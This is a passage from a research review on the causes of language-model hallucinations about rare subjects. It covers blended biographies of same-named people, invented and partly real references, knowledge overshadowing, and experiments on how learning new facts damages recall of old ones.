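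The experiment's design may explain part of this. A famous wrong candidate is easier to rule out than an obscure one because the facts that exclude the famous one appear more often in training data. Einstein, for example, can be rejected because he won the Nobel Prize, which many texts mention. But a user who asks for Hollema's biography doesn't mention the famous botanist, so nothing in particular prompts the model to check whether that botanist fits. The experiment also covers only scientists with Wikipedia pages and offers only one wrong answer, so it can't test whether models blend facts from several people.

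Another result makes a hidden preference for fame less likely. The researchers asked each model two separate yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, one for each candidate. When a model got exactly one right, its knowledge did not settle the choice, so a preference for famous names should have been easiest to see. In those cases, the models chose the more famous scientist 45% to 50% of the time. If the right answer was usually the less famous scientist here too, a model with no preference for fame would also choose the more famous one slightly less than half the time.

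Answers to the same yes-or-no questions support the idea that models sometimes confuse similar people because they fail to recall facts they know. Depending on the setting, models had answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they chose the wrong scientist. A guesser would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of this apparent knowledge is luck. The researchers suggest that strong associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or role override the fact that should decide the answer. They could not measure how common those associations were in the training text because they had no access to it.

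### False statements learned in post-training

Some false details may come from the model's own reasoning during training rather than from human-written documents. After pretraining, developers often train a model on questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, writing out its reasoning before its answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Success usually depends only on the final answer, so any false statements in the reasoning of a successful attempt also become more likely.

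Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements. They trained six open models on 3,609 questions about a set of stories and, separately, on the same number of general-knowledge questions. From attempts that ended in the right answer, they extracted false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option. They tested saved versions of the model from before and after the training step and calculated

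memorisation score = average recall of the statement in later versions − recall in the last version before the step

Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions that the models did not train on. The models therefore probably had not just become more decisive in general. They also became more likely to write the false statement in reply to the original question.

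Models learned a false statement almost equally well whether or not their reasoning later retracted it, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest for questions that a model rarely got right. Questions about rare subjects are probably among these, although Atmakuru and Goyal did not sort questions by rarity. When the options included "none of the above", models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after training had reinforced a false statement.

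In Hollema's case, an earlier version of the model might have written "Leiden" while reasoning about a question, reached the right answer and received a reward. The finished model would then link her with Leiden directly. A search of the pretraining text would find other botanists who studied there, and a researcher could easily mistake one of them for the source of the false detail.

This explanation leaves open why the earlier version wrote "Leiden". The cause could have been a famous colleague or a typical guess. The explanation also complicates any experiment that removes the colleague from the training text, because the learned link would remain unless the researcher repeated the later training as well.

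The effect is probably too small and too narrow to explain most errors about rare subjects. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a rise of about five points on multiple-choice questions does not show that a model would include the statement unprompted in a biography. The effect also applies to statements that came up in training, and no developer's set of questions is likely to cover more than a small fraction of obscure people and places. But 27% to 55% of sentences in the reasoning contained false statements, so the training reinforces many of them at once.

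### How far the evidence reaches

The first of the blending account's five claims has come closest to being tested directly. The package search found that some false names belong to other real things, but it covered software instead of people or places, and without a rate of matches expected by chance, we can't tell how many were coincidences. The second claim, that donors resemble the subject, remains untested here because the scientist experiment used only similar pairs, so it can't show whether models confuse similar people more often than dissimilar ones.

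The evidence for the third claim is weak and mixed. Wrong birthplaces are often popular cities, but a model guessing a typical birthplace would also produce that pattern, and more famous scientists were not more likely to appear as wrong answers. Supporting the fourth claim would require tracing several false details in the same answer, each to a different real subject, and these studies trace or compare only one detail at a time.

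To test the fifth claim, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the false detail changes. Ravichander and colleagues leave this to future work. Atmakuru and Goyal compared rewarded statements with unrewarded ones, so theirs is the strongest causal evidence of the group, but the source they identified is the model's own earlier output, not text about another subject.

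## Shared names and invented references

Bibliographic references and biographies of people who share a name can both reveal whether a single answer combines details from several subjects. If several people share a name, a false detail in a biography of one of them has only a few likely sources, and a checker can go through them all. For a reference, a checker can use databases to confirm the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference that published the work) and identifier separately.

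### Two men called Dick Hanley

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to 4.6 subjects on average. For each name, a search program picked the five most relevant 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The prompt contained these passages with their article titles, two worked examples, and an instruction to write an accurate biography from the passages alone.

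One of the names was Dick Hanley, which belongs to a swimmer and to a man known for American football. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, described a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The year of birth is the swimmer's and the year of death is the other man's. An ordinary factuality test checks each statement against Wikipedia separately, finds support for both years, and gives the biography 100%. The paper's alternative, D-FActScore, works as follows:

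1. Split the text into single statements.
2. Group the statements that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia article that best fits each group.
4. Check every statement in the group against that article only, and report the share that pass.

Suppose a biography contains ten statements, seven true of one Hanley and three true of the other. Its ordinary score is 100% and its D-FActScore is 70%. In a real example, a biography of John Hemming had an ordinary score of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%. It began with a historian and explorer of that name, then added the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

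Human checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Ordinary score | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama almost always wrote a single biography, even when its material came from two or more people. Llama's size made little difference to the gap between the two scores. On all 500 names, with an automatic checker, the gap was 8.6 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

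These biographies fit two of the blending account's claims, because the false details are true of other real people and one answer can combine details from several of them. They don't support the claim that the people whose details are borrowed are better documented. When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages, that person had the most page views 45% to 55% of the time. A random choice between two people would pick the one with more page views half the time.

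More importantly, the models had the donors' biographies in their input. Llama mixed up two passages when it made its mistake about Hanley, and it could have made the same mistake about two people who never appeared in its training text. The experiment shows that a model can merge two lives into one plausible life, but not that it does so when it answers from memory.

### Keeping same-named subjects apart

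A model that answers from memory has a harder task in one respect, because names in its training text don't always come with labels like "swimmer" or "American football". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two sides of the problem. The same name can refer to different people, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and different names can refer to the same thing, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team.

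Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, dealt with this problem while extracting facts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked the model for facts about one subject, then about the subjects those facts mentioned, and so on until they had 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million subjects. One fact listed "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The collection already had an entry for Munich, described as a German city. A smaller model compared that description with the new fact and classified this Munich as a different subject, so the system created a separate entry for the 2005 film. Later requests for facts about either Munich included its description.

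The finished collection has 131,990 subjects that share 41,275 names, or about three per name. The researchers checked 100 cases in which the system had treated two mentions of the same name as one subject and 100 in which it had kept them apart. It was right in 98 of the first group and all of the second. Recent models can therefore usually separate same-named subjects when they have some context. But these checks cover only the sorting of names, so a fact about the film could still end up in the city's entry if GPT-5.1 gave it when asked about the city.

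The method also suggests that a same-name mixture should count as evidence of blending only if the question makes clear which person is meant. If a botanist and a footballer are both called Geertje Hollema, a request for "a biography of Geertje Hollema" could refer to either, and a mixed answer may come from that ambiguity. If the user asks about the Dutch botanist born in 1884 and the answer includes a football career, interference between stored facts is a better explanation.

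### Elon Ganor and Elon Musk

In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, the prompt did describe the right person, the technology entrepreneur and photo artist Elon Ganor, but the model gave the name "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". The researchers listed the words most compatible with the model's internal state at each layer just before it answered. They then replaced individual words of the prompt to find out which ones affected the lists. By the final layer, descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" formed a cluster around "Musk".

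Musk shares Ganor's first name and profession and is far better documented, as the blending account requires of a donor. But the model replaced Ganor with Musk without mixing facts about the two. A typical guess would also explain the answer, since Musk is the obvious name for a technology entrepreneur called Elon. The researchers add that misleading training passages may pair these attributes with a famous person, in which case the model would be repeating an association from its training data.

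Most of the wider evidence for their explanation comes from ambiguous words. For example, a model took "bank" to mean a financial institution although the prompt mentioned a river. Across such prompts, models made fewer errors when their final internal state matched the intended meaning, with a correlation of −0.86. But a model produces its answer from this final state, so a strong correlation there is unsurprising. All four models had roughly a billion parameters or fewer, and Ganor is a single example.

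### Three false references in parts

References provide many more examples. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in various fields and found that between 14% and 95% of the references were invented, depending on the model. Some invented references reach published papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, written for a February 2027 conference, looked for such references in computing education research.

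The table breaks two of Ansari's examples and one from Denny and colleagues into their parts. The identifier is a code that links to the publication online.

| Part | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" | "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Matches no paper | Matches no paper | Real |
| Authors | Nine people who wrote a different 2020 paper together | Five people, not the authors of the paper at the identifier | Three prominent researchers who did not write the paper |
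| Venue | Wrong | A preprint server | Right |
| Identifier | None given | Belongs to an unrelated paper | Right |

The nine authors in the first reference are the best evidence of a donor. A model guessing typical names for the field would be very unlikely to list nine people who had published together in 2020, so the list almost certainly came from their paper that year. The model may have borrowed the list for a paper on stability controls, or it may have been recalling the 2020 paper and made up a title because it could not retrieve the real one, and the reference would be the same in both cases.

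This uncertainty affects most false references because a request for papers on a topic, such as power systems, doesn't specify a particular paper. There is often no way to decide which parts of the reference belong to the subject and which came from a donor. A question about Hollema does specify the subject, so everything else in the answer is either true of her or not.

The third reference is easier to interpret, because its title, venue and identifier all point to one paper and only the authors are false. David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox are prominent in computing education, but they published nothing together that year. Their names could have come from three separate papers, as the blending account would predict, or the model could have listed well-known people in the field. Their prominence alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

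The identifier in the second reference belongs to another paper, but this may be a coincidence. The preprint server arXiv numbers papers in sequence within each month, so a made-up number in the right range will usually match some paper. A match is informative only if that paper is related to the rest of the reference, and here its title and authors are completely different.

### Why the authors are so often wrong

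Denny and colleagues searched 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They checked 464 suspicious ones by hand and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Thirteen of these references were wholly invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author each, though seven also listed at least one correct author.

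How the researchers chose candidates partly explains this pattern. A reference with a real title became a candidate mainly because its authors didn't match the publisher's record. The researchers would have missed a reference with the right title and authors but a false venue. The audit establishes that such hybrids exist in published work, but its 17 to 13 split doesn't reliably show how often models produce them.

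A better estimate comes from references that models wrote from memory. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write about 108,000 references on computing topics and checked each part against a bibliographic database and the web. Authors were the least accurate part for every model, followed by venues. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B gave the right title in 40.2% of them and the right authors in 13.1%, so at least 27% of its references had a real title but the wrong authors.

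A model has more chances to make a mistake in an author list than in a year. If a paper has four authors and the model has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole list right only 13% of the time. The low score therefore doesn't mean that models get individual authors wrong more often than titles.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from Qwen's internal values. A classifier trained on one part of a reference worked well on that part but was close to chance on the others. Errors in different parts therefore seem to leave different traces, which is consistent with the parts going wrong separately. The classifiers might also do poorly on other parts because the model represents titles and lists of surnames differently, whether or not they contain errors. The classifiers can detect that a name is wrong but not where it came from.

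### Prominent names and made-up ones

One study of false references has a baseline for comparison, which much of the evidence on famous wrong answers lacks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before the spread of language models as the baseline and attributed the later excess to hallucination. They estimate that the four collections they searched had about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

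When these references listed real people as authors, those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed on real references from the same month and field. That supports the claim that donors are better documented. But the listed authors were also 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher's profile, so models invent names as well as reusing prominent ones.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that even the valid references in the affected papers leaned more towards prominent authors than those in similar papers did. They suggest that models recommend well-known researchers whether or not the reference is real. Such a preference could produce famous names in false references without any particular paper as the source. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes an earlier finding that models favour highly cited papers even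 more than human authors do.

The order of the names does not establish whether models copy author lists from real papers or assemble them from separate sources. In many fields the last author is the most senior, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in hallucinated references than in real ones. Assembling lists from separate sources could explain the difference, since copying complete lists would preserve the order. However, hallucinated references also name fewer authors, and a copied list that ends early would lose its senior author too.

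*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, also found that fabricated references had shorter author lists. Overall accuracy was 16.5%, but when three or more models gave the same reference, it was right 95.6% of the time. Models therefore seldom share a false reference. If models regularly took false details from a few famous papers, we might expect those trained on similar text to make the same mistakes more often. This is only weak evidence against blending, because two references can borrow from the same paper and still have different titles.

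### What the taxonomies record

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most noticeable fault.

| Type | Share | How the reference looks |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | No part matches a real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and false parts together |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier that belongs to a different paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | Unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
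| Semantic hallucination | 1% | An invented title that suits the topic |

These shares are rough, because the company GPTZero found the references with its own detection tool and Ansari was the only person to classify them. Ansari also gave each reference a second code, which was identifier hijacking for 29 of them. That brings the number of references with another paper's identifier to 33.

The label "total fabrication" also covers references with more real material than its definition allows. One example in this group gives a false title and authors but a real conference, ICASSP 2023. Another has a working identifier that belongs to a paper by other people. The model need not have taken ICASSP from a particular paper, since it could name the conference just by knowing where signal processing papers usually appear. Even so, a count based on this label can't be used to determine how many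 references contain borrowed parts.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) describes patterns that sound closer to blending. The researchers collected 17,443 references that four models wrote without web search, and read many of the failures. In "author bricolage", a reference lists plausible surnames from a field, but no real paper has that list of authors. In "title drift", the title is almost a paraphrase of a real one. In "venue laundering", the reference names a respectable journal or conference that never published the title. In the fourth pattern, the identifier is missing or invalid. The researchers give no counts for these patterns, and they did not trace the surnames to particular papers.

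Their automatic labels don't isolate the mixtures either. Each reference gets a score for its similarity to the closest database record:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part of a reference gets a score from 0 to 1. References that score at least 0.85 overall are labelled "existing", those below 0.60 "fabricated", and the rest "unresolved". A reference with the right title, year and venue but entirely false authors, like the one credited to Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox, scores 0.80 and is labelled "unresolved". So are real papers with incomplete records. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they judged 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still unclear.

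A label can imply an origin that nobody has checked. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses "topic-conditioned synthesis" for a realistic title that a model produced without basing it on any real work. In practice, the evidence for this label is that a search finds no matching title, which would also be true of a title made by combining two real ones.

In one of Ansari's examples, a false reference to a paper on "Neuralrgb-d" counted as a total fabrication until Ansari found the same reference in the first version of another group's preprint, which the group later corrected. Ansari suspects that a model learned the reference from the preprint and repeated it, in which case the error was copied rather than invented. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or two models could have produced it independently. A taxonomy based on appearance can't distinguish between these explanations.

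### Titles that belong to no paper

A simple blending account holds that a model's false details are true of other subjects. Wholly invented references are a problem for this account because their titles don't belong to any paper. Denny and colleagues found one reference that credits "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the audit's own authors. His name may have come from his other work, but they could find no paper with that full title.

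A supporter of blending could divide the title further and attribute "novice programming mistakes" to one paper and "a large-scale replication study" to another. But the blending account would then claim much less, because almost any plausible title on programming education consists of phrases that appear in other titles. A search would find source papers even if the model had simply put together typical phrases. If only whole titles and complete author lists count as matches, many false references contain nothing that must have come from a particular paper.

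The typical-guess account explains these cases more easily. Another of Ansari's total fabrications lists its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", stock names that need no source. But the account does not easily explain the nine power-system researchers. Invented references seem to contain both borrowed and made-up parts, sometimes side by side, and no study has measured the proportion and compared it with a chance rate.

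### Memory or reading?

For most false references in published papers, nobody knows whether the model produced them from memory. The rise that Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. They suggest that the delay may be due to models with web search and to AI research assistants that collect references automatically. If so, some of the false references arose while a system was reading real web pages, as Llama was when it merged the two Hanleys. The people who wrote the papers may also have added errors.

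A model can produce the same false detail by mixing up search results in its prompt or by drawing on its training text. Suppose a search for the botanist Geertje Hollema also returns a page about a chemist of the same name who studied at Leiden. A model that writes "Leiden" in the botanist's biography has mixed up the two pages. A model without search might write "Leiden" because of what it learned during training about a famous colleague.

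The two errors also require different experiments to identify their causes. For the reading error, a researcher can delete the chemist's page from the prompt and ask again. If "Leiden" disappears from the answer, the page probably caused the error. For the memory error, the researcher would have to remove the colleague from the training text and train the model again, which is far more expensive. Deleting a page from the prompt can't test the blending account, because that account is about what a model has stored.

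Only the references collected by Chen and colleagues and by Zhao, Tang and Qian clearly came from memory. They confirm that models can attach false authors to correct titles even with no pages to misread. In the second study, restricting references to recent years lowered the share that the checker could confirm, from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Less had probably been written about recent papers when the models were trained, so this drop resembles the fall in accuracy on rare subjects. But neither study traced the false parts to the papers they may have come from.

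## Does resemblance cause the errors?

To find out whether resemblance causes errors, researchers have to control what a model learns. A complete experiment would teach a model a few facts about a rare subject, along with facts about better-documented subjects. It would vary how many of those subjects there are and how closely they resemble the rare one, and record the model's wrong answers. Each experiment so far has controlled one part of this: how common a competing answer is, how closely new names resemble old ones, or how similar two questions are.

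### When a model ignores part of the question

Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, attribute such answers to overshadowing. If A is the common part of a question and B the rarer part that the model ignores, overshadowing occurs when

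p(y | AB) ≈ p(y | A)

The left side is the probability of an answer y given the whole question, and the right side is its probability given only the common part. Suppose a user asks where the Dutch botanist Geertje Hollema studied. If her name has no effect on the model's answer, Leiden, Utrecht and Groningen each get the same probability they would get for an unnamed Dutch botanist.

To test whether an imbalance in the training data causes this, the researchers fine-tuned five models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. In one task, the questions asked when an invented event happened. Each answer was a random year in the future, such as 2028, so the models could not have learned it in pretraining. The researchers made one answer 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common in the examples as another and calculated

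relative hallucination rate = share of rare questions that get the common answer ÷ share of common questions that get it

The division corrects for how well the model learned the common answer. If a model answers "2028" to 90% of the questions where that is right and to 45% of those where a rarer year is right, the rate is 45/90, or 50%.

For Llama-2-7B, the rate was 45.7% at a ratio of 10:1, 50.4% at 25:1, 58.8% at 50:1 and 70.5% at 100:1. It also rose with the ratio in the other four models, and in tasks about places, gender and negation. The researchers set the ratio themselves, so they could show that the training data caused the rise. Searching a finished model's training text could not have shown this. The rare answers were also in the training examples, so missing information can't explain these errors.

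### The log-linear law

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, which removed any influence from earlier knowledge. They found that the relative hallucination rate R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same number of percentage points to the rate. The same kind of formula, with different constants, relates the rate to the size of the model and to the relative length of the shared wording. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from more common ones about North Korea. The prompt is seven words long, so the relative length is 7 ÷ 1 = 7. A model that ignores "singer" may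 answer "Kim Jong Un".

The researchers then used the lines fitted to the random-token experiments to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or four percentage points when the actual rate is 50%. That is close for lines fitted to meaningless sentences, which suggests that overshadowing doesn't depend on what the words mean.

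The law can't hold for very large ratios, though, and the experiments went no further than 100:1. Llama's rate in the 2024 time task rose by 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1. If it kept rising by that much with each tenfold increase, it would reach 100% at about 1,500:1, and a famous botanist may well have more than 1,500 times as many mentions as Hollema.

More surprisingly, larger models overshadow more, according to the law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. In their earlier paper, the hallucination rate rose when they strengthened weight decay, a standard technique for helping networks generalise. This gives some support to the idea that overshadowing is a side effect of generalising.

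But the 2024 results show only a weak effect of size within one family of models. On random tokens, the average rate was 77.3% for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, between 78% and 79% for the next three sizes, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 100:1, the smallest model had a slightly higher rate than the largest. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models also recall more facts about real subjects. The law may still hold for two models that have learned the same facts equally well, but in practice a larger model's greater knowledge seems to matter much more.

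Interference from crowded storage should shrink as networks get wider. So if larger models really do overshadow more, the cause is probably how they generalise rather than a lack of room.

### One copied answer

The 2025 paper prints a sample of its location task at a ratio of 5:1. Each question asks where an event took place, and the answer is Dubai for five events and Istanbul for one. The Dubai events include a composer accepting a job, a musician starting to learn jazz, and a geographical survey. The Istanbul event is a company moving its headquarters. If the model answers "Dubai" for the company, the answer need not come from any particular event. The typical-guess account would predict this error because Dubai is the most common answer to questions of that form.

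But if one famous subject dominates the common part of a question, overshadowing produces an answer with a recognisable donor. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named an author of a different, much better-known paper on scaling laws. The better-known paper resembles the donor that the blending account describes, but this is a single example, and nobody removed that paper from the training data to see whether the answer changed.

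Each of these errors also copies a single fact whole. The 2024 paper calls them "amalgamated" because they attach the answer from one true statement to the question from another. Each question has a single short answer, so the experiments could not test whether a model combines facts about several subjects in one answer, such as a biography with one person's birthplace and another's employer.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

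Kaplan and colleagues varied resemblance directly in their work on how learning new facts damages a model's recall of old ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other well-known facts, outside the fine-tuning data, rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the new facts, so the drop came from learning those facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

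To find out which new facts reduce a model's accuracy on facts it already knew, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place is in, and the model learned all the new facts in both conditions. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places it had known well fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places, but by at most 4 points after training on the random identifiers.

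They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representations of each kind resembled those of real cities. They then trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 facts about each kind.

| Kind of name | Average overlap with real cities | Loss of accuracy on known places (points) |
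|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

More overlap led to more damage at every step. Since the overlap existed before training, the damage can't have produced it. This is the strongest evidence so far that resemblance between subjects causes errors. The effect does not depend on resemblance between the answers. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, the model still lost 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and about 4 with a million random identifiers.

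### Why capacity and habit do not explain the loss

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a general limit on capacity is not the main reason the model loses old facts, because it stored a million facts about random identifiers with almost no loss. If lack of room were the main reason, a million new facts should do about the same damage whatever the places are called. Capacity might still matter for a model closer to its limit.

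A second possible explanation is that the model learned to answer confidently whether or not it knew the answer, because every question it didn't know came with an answer to imitate. But that would have harmed both versions of the model equally. One was trained on such questions about random identifiers and the other on the same number about name-like places, and only the second got much worse.

The researchers also tried to prevent the loss with self-distillation, which uses a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version of itself. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, this cut the loss from about 10 points to 3. Applying the penalty to only the 76 most likely tokens at each position worked equally well, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect, and a comparable penalty on changes to the parameters had none either. The damage therefore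 seems to arise in the competition between plausible answers, which fits the idea of a shared store.

None of this evidence shows which subject a wrong fact came from. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a model that learns "Bergadena is in Greece" and then places Milan in Greece, but they do not report which wrong countries the model gave. If interference works as in the illustration, a model that misplaces Milan should usually put it in the country of the invented places most similar to it. If the wrong countries are unrelated to those places, the new facts have only made the model forget the right country, and something else determines its wrong answers.

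Some of their measurements inside the model complicate the simplest account of blending, in which the model's representation of Milan becomes more like that of Bergadena. During training, the representations of real and invented places moved apart, and their average cosine similarity fell by about 0.09. For pairs with the same correct country, the share of likely answers they had in common fell from about 45% to 17%. The researchers suggest that the model gave the new places a separate region of its representation space and pushed the real ones aside. A displaced city could lose its link to its own country without becoming linked to that of any particular neighbour.

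### A formula for forgetting

The same paper derives an approximate formula for how likely the model is to forget a fact:

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m ÷ (η × √(M × r² ÷ d)))

Here m is the right answer's lead in score over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, and η is the learning rate (the size of each training step). M is the number of new facts, r² is their average squared overlap with the old subject, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's representations. The function g falls as the quantity in brackets rises, so a fact with a large lead is safer and a wider network forgets less. Quadrupling the number of new facts has the same effect as doubling their overlap.

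The square root comes from adding up many small disturbances. Each new fact pushes the scores of the possible answers for Milan up or down a little, and the researchers assume these pushes form a random walk. After many of them, a wrong answer's score may end up above Italy's. If a million invented places are spread over 200 countries, each country has about 5,000 of them. Forgetting of this kind would come from the small effects of thousands of facts, far more than the few that "blending" implies.

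The formula correctly predicts that more facts do more damage when the type of name stays the same, and that more overlap does more damage when the number of facts stays the same. But if we take the measured overlaps literally, it fails when both change at once. For a million random identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45, M × r² is at least about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1, so the formula predicts more forgetting from the identifiers. In the experiments, the model lost at most 4 points from the identifiers and 10.3 from the name-like places.

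The raw cosine probably overstates how similar the identifiers are to real cities, because a language model's representations often share a large component regardless of topic. The raw representations in *Knowledge in Superposition* had the same problem. The formula is only qualitative, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the experiments.

### Shared wording or shared meaning

"Bergadena" resembles Bergamo in meaning, because the model represents it as something like a city, and in spelling, because the two names share a piece of text. The blending account is mainly about resemblance in meaning, but the spelling and apparent meaning of Kaplan and colleagues' names changed together. A classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's internal values gave name-like places an average probability of 71% and random identifiers 29%. Replacing tokens therefore made the names both less familiar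 and less city-like.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated resemblance in wording from resemblance in meaning, though between questions rather than subjects. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of this group and kept the other half for testing. In four further versions, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies it had not been trained on.

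| Attribute taught with unfamiliar people | Accuracy on that attribute for the test people, familiar training only | Accuracy after training with unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by more than half each time, but mostly for the attribute the model had just been taught. After learning unfamiliar people's birth years, the model still gave the right death year for 61.8% of the test people, down from 65.0%. The people in all three groups had the same kinds of name and career, so differences in resemblance can't explain why accuracy fell so much more for birth years than for death years.

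To see how the damage spreads, the researchers used questions that need a short calculation, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. They wrote one version with the same meaning in different words (whether the year belongs to "the category of odd values") and another with almost the same words but a different meaning (whether the year is even). They then trained the model on the original questions about unfamiliar people and measured how much accuracy fell on each version.

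| Wording compared with the training question | Meaning | Share of tokens in common | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.90 |

Changing the meaning of a similarly worded question reduced the loss by only about two points, while rewording it without changing its meaning reduced the loss by twelve. If interference between subjects works the same way, Hollema's false details would tend to come from people with similar names, whatever their profession. That would fit cases like Elon Ganor and Elon Musk better than cases where the details come from another Dutch botanist with a dissimilar name. But a question's wording and a subject's identity may affect a model differently, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on people,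 varying their names and careers separately.

Dang and colleagues trace the damage to the model's attention mechanism. After training on unfamiliar people, the model attended less to the person's name in a question and more to the words around it. It made more errors when this shift was larger. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values, the model lost much less accuracy on the attribute taught with unfamiliar people. The shift is therefore probably part of the cause.

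When a model ignores the name in a question, it has to answer from the rest of the question. This is overshadowing. Asked where someone studied, the model would name a university that is common in answers to that question. Such an answer fits the typical-guess account better than blending, but the researchers did not check which universities the model named.

The lost facts were apparently still in the model. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained it on unfamiliar people first and used familiar people for the last 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the test people returned almost to the level of a model trained only on familiar people. The final batch contained no facts about the test people, so the model can't have relearned them and must have regained access to facts it already had. Interference can thus produce the kind of error that the failed-recall account describes.

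### From well-known facts to rare subjects

Kaplan and colleagues' main results concern facts the model had known well, such as which country Milan is in. The blending account is about facts the model knows only weakly, which should be more vulnerable according to the forgetting formula.

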